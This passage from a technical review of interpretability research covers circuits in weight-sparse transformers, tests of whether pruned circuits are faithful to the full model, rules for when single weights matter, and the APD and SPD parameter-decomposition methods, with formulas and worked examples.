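The long-list attack also works on dense models of similar capability, so the weakness isn't specific to weight-sparse training. This doesn't show that dense models also average over brackets, since they might fail on long lists for some other reason. There is some broader evidence that the two kinds of model behave alike: across individual tokens, the losses of a weight-sparse and a dense model have a correlation of 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 between two dense models trained from different random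 starts. Gao and colleagues also made a first attempt to connect the two kinds of model directly, by training "bridges" that translate between their activations.

### Tracking the type of a variable

The third circuit is for a version of the set-or-string task in which the variable is always called `current`. The code begins with either `current = set()` or `current = ""`, continues with other lines, and ends with `current` again. The model then has to choose between `.add` and `+=`.

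The model needs the variable's type, which is at the token `set()` or `""`, but that token doesn't contain the variable's name. Gao and colleagues believe the model solves this in two steps. First, head 73 in layer 4, which attends to recent tokens, copies the embedding of `current` into the position of `set()`, so that position holds both the name and the type. Then, when `current` appears again at the end, head 26 in layer 6 uses the name as both query and key to attend to the `set()` token. It copies the type from there to the final position, where the model uses it to produce the answer.

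This explanation is less complete than the other two. It involves four query-key channels and three value channels, not all of which have a clear meaning on their own. Gao and colleagues inferred the algorithm by inspecting the circuit and describe their diagram of it as a rough schematic.

### The work behind each circuit and the edges left over

Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time. The pruning algorithm leaves some nodes that hardly affect the task loss, which Gao and colleagues removed by hand. They also tested their description of each node by manually patching its activation. They pruned nodes because it is computationally simpler, but they suggest that pruning edges directly would be better.

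Ideally, researchers wouldn't need a task at all. They could work out what a neuron responds to, follow its few edges to other nodes, and find circuits nobody had thought to look for. How realistic this is depends on how many edges lead out of a circuit's components, including edges that have nothing to do with the task:

| Circuit | Components described | Edges connecting them to the rest of the model |
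|---|---|---|
| String closing | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Nesting depth | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 on nodes left out of the description |
| Variable type | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 |

Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find the string-closing circuit without the task's prompts, since only 32 of the edges lead outside it. They expect this to be hard for the other two tasks. The 1,217 extra edges in the nesting circuit belong to 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last MLP layer, the parts that count as redundant in the simplified description.

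Many nodes also have more than one meaning or more than one level of activation. In the nesting circuit, one node takes distinct values outside lists, inside flat lists and inside nested lists. Such a node is easy enough to understand, but knowing whether it is on or off isn't sufficient. Circuits for more complex tasks are harder to interpret because a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other work, though much less so than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A little superposition across small groups of nodes may be useful to a model even when its weights are sparse, or the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels where a typical sparse autoencoder has millions of features.

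## Independent tests of weight-sparse circuits and single weights

A pruned circuit can perform a task well and still work differently from the model it came from. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori replicated the OpenAI results during a fellowship at Anthropic and looked for such differences. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later studied when each individual weight matters, without extracting a circuit.

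### Smaller circuits on English text

Drori trained four two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of simple English stories. The dense model has 128 residual channels and 1.4 million parameters. The three weight-sparse models are much wider. The first has 1,024 channels and keeps 1 weight in 64, or 0.5 million nonzero parameters. The second has 3,072 channels and keeps 1 in 200, or 1.3 million, and the third has 4,096 channels and keeps 1 in 500, or 0.9 million.

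Drori then pruned each model on three tasks:

- **Pronouns.** The model has to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or the same kind of sentence about Mia with "she". There are five male and five female names.
- **Indirect objects.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the last word has to match the gender of the first name. This is a simplified version of a standard test in circuit research.
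- **Question marks.** The model has to end a short sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

On the first two tasks, every weight-sparse model had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the three did, and the reduction was smaller. Drori kept only the question-mark prompts that the dense model answered correctly and fairly confidently, which may have given the dense model an advantage.

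Gao and colleagues reported a 16-fold difference in the number of edges. Drori counted nodes instead and found that their number usually falls too. The comparison is only approximate because Drori didn't give the models equal numbers of nonzero parameters.

The circuits also looked interpretable. In the question-mark circuit, one value channel is positive on words such as "why", "are" and "do" and negative on pronouns. The attention head gives more weight to earlier tokens, so its output is positive for "do you", where the question word comes first, and negative for "you do". Drori suspects this explanation is incomplete, because the attention only roughly decreases with position.

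Drori made one change to the pruning method that may matter for the results below. Drori used zero ablation instead of mean ablation, because it usually gave much smaller circuits. (One commenter on the post was surprised, having generally found the opposite.)

### Circuits that work differently from the model

Earlier research on vision models found that choosing which parts of a network to keep can make it perform well even when its weights are random. A pruning method might therefore create a circuit for a task instead of finding one the model already uses.

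To test for this, Drori replaced the answers in the pronoun task with nonsense. The correct next word became "is" after a sentence about a male name and "when" after one about a female name. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still produced a circuit that followed it. With about 30 nodes, the circuit's loss was below 0.05 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 95% for the "correct" word. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The nonsense circuit is larger, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few. A small circuit with a low loss is therefore weak evidence that the full model contains the same mechanism.

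The ordinary pronoun circuit has a different problem. It leaves out how its one attention head finds the name, which is a large part of what there is to explain. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the sentence passes on little except the name. According to Drori, the full model couldn't have used this shortcut.

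The bracket-counting circuit also averages over all the tokens, but in this case the full model's failures on long lists are separate evidence that that model averages over them too.

Drori also compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning, and found three that changed their meaning:

| Node | In the pruned circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, indirect objects | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
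| Attention output in layer 1, indirect objects | Gives the gender of the first name at the last token | Doesn't depend on the first name at the last token |
| MLP output in layer 1, question marks | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | Doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question |

The first change is the mildest, since the node distinguishes male from female names in both the pruned circuit and the full model. The other two nodes can't have the same function in the full model, because there they don't carry the information that function requires. Someone who labelled these nodes from the pruned circuit alone would mislabel them.

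### A circuit that fails where the model succeeds

If a circuit is faithful, it should also behave like the full model on prompts that weren't used for pruning. Drori tested this on the indirect-object task by pruning only on prompts in which the two names have opposite genders. A model can answer all of these prompts correctly either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. These rules disagree when both names have the same gender. For "when rita was at the park, mia hugged", the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him".

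The full model with 3,072 channels gives the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% when the genders differ and 81% when they are the same. It must therefore rely mostly on the first rule, because the second would be wrong on every same-gender prompt.

Drori pruned this model 100 times, varying the random starting point and the order of the data. Seventy-seven runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so they evidently used the second rule. Others did much better on the same prompts, though only the random seed differed.

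*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines circuit non-uniqueness as two different circuits both keeping nearly all of a model's performance on a task, and calls it strong if the circuits have few edges in common. This matters in Drori's runs because the circuits agree on the prompts used for pruning, so their loss on those prompts can't show which of them resembles the model.

Including same-gender prompts in the pruning data would probably remove this failure. But a researcher would have to know in advance which rules to tell apart, and the nonsense task suggests that pruning can fit a small set of prompts in many ways.

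### How normalisation helps a small circuit

One reason small circuits do so well is the normalisation step before the unembedding. It divides the residual stream $h$ by its root-mean-square size, so the unembedding receives

$$\hat{h} = \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}$$

up to some learned scaling. Pruning removes most of what the layers write to the stream, so $\mathrm{RMS}(h)$ gets smaller and the division makes whatever is left larger.

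Suppose 50 nodes in the full model each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 5, and the stream has a size of 10. After normalisation, the signal is 0.5. If pruning keeps only five of these nodes, their total falls to 0.5, but if the stream also shrinks to a size of 1, the normalised signal is still 0.5. The other 45 nodes then look unnecessary, because the circuit gets the full effect without them.

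Drori prevented this by freezing the normalisation. For each batch of text, Drori ran the full model, saved the sizes it divided by, and used them in the pruned model. In the example, the five nodes would then produce a signal of only 0.05. As expected, circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss.

Freezing the normalisation did not consistently make the circuits more faithful. On same-gender prompts, circuits for the indirect-object task did better with freezing in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori found this surprising, but still thinks freezing is the right choice in principle.

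The settings for pruning could explain the discrepancy. Drori searched for the best settings once for each model and task, then used them in all 100 runs. One model's settings may happen to favour the first rule while the other's don't. In that case the 100 runs are less independent than they appear, and the difference between the two models is only weak evidence about the effect of normalisation.

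### What is wrong with the pruning method

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but says the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. A model can have simple mechanisms even if a particular method extracts the wrong ones. But the main numerical evidence for weight-sparse training is that it produces smaller circuits, and this kind of pruning was used to find them. It is not yet known whether weight-sparse models would still have smaller circuits under a more faithful method, and Drori suggests testing this next.

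It's also unclear how far the faults apply to the original circuits. Drori's models have fewer layers than most of the original ones, but Drori's use of zero ablation is probably a more important difference. Drori says in hindsight that mean ablation may have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuits would then have had about 100 nodes, which is a lot for such a simple task. Tests on ordinary text and on the unpruned model give further support to the circuits that Gao and colleagues explained by hand, but the circuits behind the 16-fold average mostly lack such support.

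A better measure of faithfulness is hard to design. Drori ranked all of a model's nodes by how much ablating each one raised the task loss, then checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that these nodes only keep activations in their normal range, much like a constant bias. If so, a circuit could reasonably leave them out.

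A commenter who works on parameter decomposition had seen similar failures and suggested a cause. Because pruning removes everything outside the circuit, it can keep one node and remove another that normally cancels its effect. Suppose one node raises the logit for "is" by 3 after a male name, and another lowers it by 3. In the full model, they cancel. If pruning keeps the first and removes the second, the circuit predicts "is", which the nonsense task rewards.

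The commenter proposed removing only some of the discarded nodes in each test, chosen either at random or by an adversary to do the most damage. In the example, the second node would sometimes stay and cancel the first, so the circuit would fail the test. The commenter added that this makes it unnecessary to freeze the normalisation. However, the adversary needs restrictions, because otherwise it can exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues later reported that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying the nodes a model really uses, and said this casts some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks.

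### A rule for when a weight matters

Testing one weight at a time avoids much of this problem, because the rest of the model stays intact. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested randomly chosen nonzero weights this way. They used the whole range of text a model was trained on, or the closest available substitute, instead of prompts for a single task. Marin-Llobet's goal for the project was to write a short piece of code that correctly predicts when a weight matters (quoted in Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

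For each weight, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model with and without the weight, and measure the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions at every token. Keep the positions that account for 90% of the total divergence.
2. Show these positions to a language model and have it write candidate rules, by default 100 per weight. Each rule is a short Python function that looks at a token and up to eight tokens on either side, and returns true or false.
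3. Test each rule by ablating the weight everywhere except where the rule is true, and then by doing the reverse.

Let $L_{\text{full}}$ be the loss of the intact model and $L_{\text{abl}}$ the loss with the weight ablated everywhere. $L_{\text{rule}}$ is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule is true, and $L_{\text{other}}$ the loss with it restored only where the rule is false. The two scores are

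$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{other}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that is restored when the weight operates only where the rule is true, and inverse is the share restored when it operates only where the rule is false. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a weight as interpretable if its best rule has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25.

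One weight in the OpenAI model, for example, has a rule that is true only on the Python keywords `import` and `from`. Ablating the weight changes the average loss by about 0.0004 nats. Restoring it on those two keywords recovers the full effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovers none.

Recovery can also exceed 1. In one of Drori's weight-sparse models, a weight with a rule for the word "as" has a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. The model does better when this weight is active only where the rule is true than when it is active everywhere, so the weight appears to do some harm on other text.

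A rule also has to be true at no more than half of all positions. Without this limit, a random rule that is true at 90% of positions would pass easily, because it would recover about 90% of the effect and leave about 10% for the inverse. With the limit, a random rule's expected recovery is at most 0.5, well below the threshold.

### How many weights have a rule

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied this to the OpenAI model trained on Python, to a weight-sparse and a dense model from Drori's study, and to Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on a broad mix of text. OpenAI has not released its model's training data, so they used a public collection of Python code instead.

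The best of 100 rules may do well on one body of text by luck, so they rechecked each rule on text that the rule-writing model had not seen. In a stricter test, they scored each weight on 10 separate samples of new text. To pass, a weight had to meet the threshold and score confidently above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

| Model | Passes on new text | Passes the strict test |
|---|---|---|
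| OpenAI, weight-sparse (Python) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, weight-sparse (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (mixed text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages count only nonzero weights, so the zeros in the sparse models don't raise their rates. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they were trained on the same stories. The sparse model's rate is about twice the dense model's on new text and more than six times as high under the strict test. The OpenAI model's higher rate is harder to interpret because that model was trained on Python, where a short rule about nearby tokens may be more likely to work.

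The gap widens under the strict test because many of the dense models' passes depend on the sample. After Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed the variation due to sampling, about 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights remained in the weight-sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m.

The study's headline figures differ between versions. An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which are the rates on new text before the strict test. The abstract of the July 2026 version gives 12–31% for sparse models. That range falls between the two columns of the table, and the abstract doesn't explain how it relates to them.

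The rates also depend on the procedure. They varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, and stronger language models found more rules that worked. Trying more candidate rules per weight also raised the rates, up to about 100 candidates. The ranking of the four models stayed the same throughout, so it is much more reliable than any single percentage.

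### What a rule leaves out

Even in the OpenAI model, 85% of the nonzero weights fail the strict test. Some have too little effect to measure, and weights with larger effects were more likely to pass. Others may have a clear role that the rules can't express, because a Python function over nearby tokens can't easily check whether a phrase refers to a person or track something over a whole passage.

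One weight in the string-closing circuit shows how much the choice of rules matters. It makes the model less likely to close a string too early, so its importance depends on whether a string is still open. When rules could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they could also use the previous eight tokens, the best score rose to 0.83. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their rates as a lower bound on what the method could find.

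Rules for single weights can add detail to a description of a neuron. One neuron in Drori's weight-sparse model looks like a detector for verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, but only 20 had effects large enough to analyse. Six of these respond to verbs of speech and raise the neuron's activation. Three respond to words such as "thought" and "believed" and lower it, which helps the neuron distinguish speaking from thinking. Most of the others respond to punctuation. The neuron's activation is a single number, so it can't show these contributions separately. Some of the rules are weak, such as the one for "would" and "could", which has a recovery of only 0.27.

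The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. The rule for `import` and `from` identifies the tokens where that weight has its effect, but not what the neuron does with the input, which later parts of the model use the result, or which predictions improve. To find that out, someone would still have to follow the connections through the model.

Ablating one weight at a time can also miss redundant weights. If either of two weights is enough to produce the same effect, removing one changes almost nothing, so both look unimportant. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim took their new text from the same kinds of source as the text used to write the rules. They have not tested whether a rule still holds on unfamiliar text, where many of Drori's circuits stopped matching the model.

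## Splitting trained weights by attribution and by random ablation

Few individual weights in a dense model can be explained on their own, so parameter decomposition tries to find units that are easier to explain by splitting the trained weights into a sum of simpler pieces. Researchers developed two methods for this in 2025. One uses gradients to estimate which pieces matter on a given input, and the other learns which ones matter by scaling pieces down by random amounts.

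### Writing a network as a sum

Suppose one lists all of a network's weights in a single long vector, $\theta^*$. A network with 100,000 weights then corresponds to one point in a space with 100,000 dimensions, called parameter space. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed writing this vector as a sum:

$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

Each parameter component $P_c$ has one value for each weight in $\theta^*$, although many of these values may be zero. A component is therefore a network with the same architecture as the original, and one can run it alone or add it to other components and run the sum.

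For example, a language model might store the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers, and each neuron might have other uses. Braun and colleagues expect that a single vector in parameter space still captures the fact. Removing this vector should change the model's output when the model uses the fact, but not otherwise.

There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum, so the method uses three criteria to choose one. Faithfulness requires the components to add up to the original weights, minimality requires the network to use few components on each input, and simplicity requires each component to occupy few layers and have a low rank in each. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can write to, so a rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one.

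Minimality and simplicity both follow from trying to describe what the network does on each input in as few bits as possible. Identifying one of $C$ components takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and describing its effect takes $\alpha$ bits per rank. With 1,024 components and $\alpha = 8$, an active rank-one component takes 10 + 8 = 18 bits to describe. Two of them take 36 bits, but merging them into one rank-two component reduces this to 10 + 16 = 26, because only one component has to be identified. On inputs where only one of the two would be active, the merged component still takes 26 bits instead of 18. In this example, merging uses fewer bits on average if both pieces are active on more than about 44% of the inputs where either is active.

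Parameter faithfulness also limits how finely a decomposition can divide a network. If a layer applies a single linear map to every input, a transcoder can approximate it with more and more specialised features. But parameter components have to add up to the layer's weights, so adding more of them doesn't help, and the best description is one component that contains the whole map.

### When a component counts as unused

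Components can add up to the right weights and still have nothing to do with how the network works. Suppose someone trains 99 new networks from scratch, each of which is good at one of the original network's tasks, and uses them as the first 99 components. The last component is whatever is left over:

$$P_{100} = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{99} P_c$$

The 100 components add up exactly to the original weights, and on any input a single component is enough to get the right output. But the 99 new networks may work quite differently from the original, so the decomposition has parameter faithfulness without mechanistic faithfulness.

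Braun and colleagues exclude such cases with a stricter definition, under which components are unused only if any combination of them can be removed, completely or partially, without changing the output. The example fails this test because adding half of the leftover component to one of the new networks would almost certainly ruin its output.

Testing every combination of removals is impossible. If 95 of 100 components are unused, there are $2^{95}$ ways to choose which of them to remove completely, and infinitely many ways to remove them partially. The two methods differ mainly in how they approximate the test.

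Both methods also assume that a network's mechanisms sum to its weights. Theoretical constructions for computing in superposition have this property, at least approximately, but Braun and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether real networks do.

### Choosing components by their gradients

Braun and colleagues call their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It keeps the original network fixed and trains only the components. Each training step goes as follows:

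1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs, and use backpropagation to compute the gradient of every output with respect to every weight.
2. Use the gradients to give each component a score on each input, called its attribution.
3. Select the components with the highest attributions.
4. Add up the selected components and run the network again with only these weights.

If $f_o$ is output number $o$ of $d$, and $i$ runs over the weights, the attribution of component $c$ on input $x$ is

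$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\right)^2}$$

The inner sum estimates how much subtracting the component from the weights would change output $o$. It assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the component is removed.

Step 3 depends on a setting $k$, the average number of components to use per input. The method selects components across the whole batch at once, so some inputs can get more than others. With $k = 1.28$ and 2,048 inputs, for example, it keeps the 2,621 highest attributions in the batch.

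The components then change to reduce three losses. Let $s_c(x)$ be 1 if component $c$ is selected for input $x$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \sum_i \Bigl(\theta^*_i - \sum_c P_{c,i}\Bigr)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\Bigl(f(x \mid \theta^*),\; f\bigl(x \mid \textstyle\sum_c s_c(x)\,P_c\bigr)\Bigr)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_c s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

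The faithfulness loss is zero when the components add up to the original weights. The minimality loss compares the outputs of the two runs using a distance $D$, such as the squared error or the KL divergence. Since $k$ already limits the number of components, this loss trains the selected ones to do the whole computation. The total loss is the faithfulness loss plus a weighted sum of the other two.

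The simplicity loss penalises singular values. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices whose input directions are perpendicular to each other, as are their output directions. The singular values $\lambda$ are the strengths of these rank-one matrices, and the rank of the full matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. In the formula, $l$ indexes the weight matrices and $m$ indexes the singular values of each.

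This favours low rank. For example, a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 5 has the same Frobenius norm as one with singular values 3 and 4, since $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. But with $p = 1$ their penalties are 5 and 7, and with $p = 0.9$ they are about 4.3 and 6.2, so the rank-one matrix has the lower penalty. With $p = 2$ both penalties would be 25. A value of $p$ no larger than 1 also keeps pushing a singular value down as it gets close to zero, so weak directions tend to disappear completely.

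In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the second run to match the original network's neuron activations, because the components might otherwise reach the right output in a different way. Matching every activation could be too strict, since theories of superposition predict that even unused components add some noise inside the network. They left open how strictly to enforce the match.

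### Toy models with known mechanisms

A decomposition is easiest to check on a network whose mechanisms are already known, so both methods were developed on toy models. The simplest is a network that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study superposition. It passes a list of features through a narrow layer and tries to recover them:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The smallest version has five features and two hidden dimensions. Each feature is zero 95% of the time, so two features are rarely active together. The matrix $W$ has one column per feature, and training typically places the five columns at the corners of a regular pentagon.

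When only feature 3 is active, the network uses only column 3, and the ReLU removes most of the interference with the other features. The mechanisms should therefore be five rank-one matrices, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. Standard matrix methods such as singular value decomposition split a rank-two matrix into at most two pieces, so they can't find these five matrices.

APD found five components that closely match the columns in direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but on average they were only 89% as long. Braun and colleagues call this shrinkage. A version with 40 features and 10 dimensions gave similar results, with a cosine similarity of 0.996 and 94% of the length. The smaller version was hard to train and worked only after Braun and colleagues changed how they computed the attributions. The same change did not help in other models.

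The second toy model has 50 neurons in one MLP layer and 100 inputs, each of which is nonzero 1% of the time. For each input $x_i$, it has to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. The trained network has a lower loss than the obvious solution of giving 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignoring the other 50. It treats all the inputs about equally and uses several neurons for each. Braun and colleagues call this compressed computation.

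APD split the MLP's weights into 130 components, more than the 100 inputs, because some components become inactive during training and never recover. For each input, it found a component that uses largely the same neurons as the original network does for that input. Removing a random half of the components barely changed the output as long as the components for the active inputs stayed, but the error rose sharply when those were removed. Some components also helped compute the output for a second input, so removing them caused errors whenever that input was active.

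A third model has the same task but splits the 50 neurons between two layers. APD again found components for individual inputs, and these spanned both layers, but more of them combined two inputs. The last model was written by hand and uses ten neurons to approximate each of four trigonometric functions. APD assigned most weights to the right function in the best run, but small changes to the settings led to very different results.

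### What compressed computation turned out to be

The compressed-computation model was meant to show that parameter decomposition could separate a network's computations even when they outnumber its neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they were unsure whether it was true computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) finds that the model probably does not compute in superposition.

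The problem comes from the residual stream, where the model represents its 100 inputs as random directions in 1,000 channels and reads the outputs from the same directions. These directions are nearly perpendicular, but the cosine between any two is typically around 0.03 in magnitude. Each output therefore picks up a little of every other active input, and the MLP can lower the loss by correcting for this mixing.

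The 2025 analysis separated the mixing from the ReLU task. The network's advantage over the obvious solution grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it. The advantage therefore seems to have come from the noise, and the network doesn't provide evidence that 50 neurons can usefully compute 100 ReLU functions.

This weakens the test, but it is still useful because the trained weights treat each input differently, so a decomposition can be right or wrong about them. However, success on this model doesn't show that a method can separate computations in superposition. A later variant may be a better test of that. It removes the residual connection and uses a loss based on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The trained network then appears to compute all 100 functions in superposition, using five to seven neurons for each.

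### Memory, settings and misleading gradients

APD takes a lot of memory and compute, even on toy models. Each component contains as many numbers as the set of weights being decomposed. The compressed-computation MLP has 100,000 weights, so 130 components take about 13 million numbers. A network with 100 million weights and 10,000 components would need a trillion. Computing the attributions also takes one backward pass per output, and a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary.

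The results depend heavily on $k$, which one would not know in advance for a real network. In the compressed-computation model, an average of one input is active at a time, but some examples have two or three. Setting $k = 1$ to match the average therefore often leaves too few components for the active inputs, which encourages components that handle two inputs each. Braun and colleagues chose $k = 1.28$ to avoid this. With that value, the method often has more components to use than there are active inputs, and it spreads the computation for some inputs over several components. The weights of the three losses also need careful tuning.

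Attributions can also be wrong, because a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens with scores of 10 and 0, and one component is responsible for the whole score of 10. The first token gets a share of 0.99995. This share hardly responds to small changes in the score, so the gradient predicts that removing the component would lower it by about 0.0005. Removing the component would actually make both scores 0 and lower the share to 0.5, a drop about a thousand times as large. APD could therefore leave out this component even though the head depends on it.

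*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) tried a variant that decomposes gradients instead of weights. The method computes the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the difference between a model's outputs on two inputs. It then looks for low-rank directions, a few of which can approximately reconstruct each gradient. It worked on toy models and found many seemingly interpretable directions in one attention block of a small TinyStories model, but with a reconstruction error of 40%. It also still relies on gradients to represent larger changes.

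Braun and colleagues partly remedied APD's sensitivity to $k$ by limiting each component to rank one in every layer of the two-layer model. With this limit, no component could fully handle two inputs, and the computation for an input was much less likely to spread over several components.

### Rank-one subcomponents with a learned importance

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, start from rank-one pieces and replace attributions with a learned prediction. Their method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as a sum of subcomponents:

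$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U^l_c\,(V^l_c)^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads the direction $V^l_c$ from the matrix's input and writes the direction $U^l_c$ to the matrix's output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so five of them can represent the five columns in the superposition model.

A subcomponent of a matrix with 1,000 rows and 50 columns takes 1,050 numbers, compared with 50,000 for a full copy. For the compressed-computation model, 100 subcomponents in each of the two MLP matrices take 210,000 numbers, about a sixtieth of what APD needs. SPD also doesn't need a simplicity loss, because every subcomponent is already as simple as a matrix can be. But a mechanism that has a higher rank or extends over several layers has to be put back together afterwards from subcomponents that are active on the same inputs.

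To determine which subcomponents the network needs, SPD learns a causal importance for each one, a number $g$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. If $g$ is 1, the network needs the whole subcomponent, and if $g$ is 0, removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged. If $g$ is 0.95, removing up to 5% of the subcomponent has little effect.

A very small MLP predicts the importance of each subcomponent. Its only input is the subcomponent's inner activation, which measures how strongly the direction it reads is present:

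$$g^l_c(x) = \sigma\bigl(\gamma^l_c(h^l_c)\bigr), \qquad h^l_c = (V^l_c)^\top a^l(x)$$

Here $a^l(x)$ is the vector that the original network multiplies by $W^l$, $\gamma^l_c$ is the small MLP, and $\sigma$ clips the MLP's output to the range from 0 to 1. During training, $\sigma$ has a slight slope outside this range so that gradients don't vanish there. In most of the experiments, the MLP has 16 hidden neurons and 49 parameters, so it adds little computation.

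### Removing subcomponents by random amounts

The importance sets a lower limit on a random mask. At every training step, SPD draws a number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, with every value equally likely, and multiplies the subcomponent by

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

The mask is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between $g$ and 1. Over many steps, the method tries many combinations of complete and partial removals, as the stricter definition of an unused component requires.

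Setting every mask to its lower limit $g$ would be simpler, but it would allow the false decomposition with a leftover component, because the leftover pieces would have an importance of 0 and never be used in a run. Random masks add these pieces back at random strengths, which disrupts the output, so training has to shrink them or make them harmless. A commenter on Drori's study proposed the same kind of random removal to avoid false circuits.

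SPD has four losses. $N$ is the total number of weights, $L$ is the number of matrices, and $W'$ stands for the masked weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(W^l_{ij} - \sum_c U^l_{i,c}V^l_{c,j}\Bigr)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} = D\bigl(f(x \mid W'),\; f(x \mid W)\bigr)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D\bigl(f(x \mid W^1, \ldots, W'^l, \ldots, W^L),\; f(x \mid W)\bigr)$$

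$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \sum_{l,c} |g^l_c(x)|^p$$

The faithfulness loss has the same purpose as in APD. The stochastic loss compares the masked network with the original. Masking everything at once makes this comparison noisy, so the layerwise loss masks one matrix at a time and leaves the others as they were. One random draw per step is enough for both. Without the importance loss, the method could set every importance to 1, never remove anything and reproduce the output perfectly. This loss gives it a reason to lower the importances wherever it can. The total is

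$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}$$

### One step with three subcomponents

Suppose a network has a single matrix with three subcomponents and a single output, which is simply the sum of their contributions. On the current input, their importances are 1, 0.3 and 0:

| | Subcomponent 1 | Subcomponent 2 | Subcomponent 3 |
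|---|---|---|---|
| Causal importance $g$ | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Possible masks | 1 only | 0.3 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Random draw $r$ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Mask $m$ | 1 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Full contribution to the output | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Masked contribution | 2 | 0.065 | 0 |

The original output is 2.1 and the masked output is 2.065, so the squared error is 0.035², or about 0.0012. Subcomponent 3 reads a direction that is absent from this input, so its mask makes no difference. With $p = 1$ and $\beta_3 = 0.003$, the values Bushnaq and colleagues used for the smallest superposition model, the importance loss adds 0.003 × (1 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.0039.

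Averaged over draws, the squared error from subcomponent 2 is $(0.1^2/3)(1-g)^2$, and the penalty on its importance $g$ is $0.003\,g$. Counting only one of the two reconstruction losses, the sum of the error and the penalty is smallest at $g = 0.55$, so training would raise the importance from 0.3. If the subcomponent contributed only 0.05, the penalty would outweigh any reduction in error, and the importance would fall to 0.

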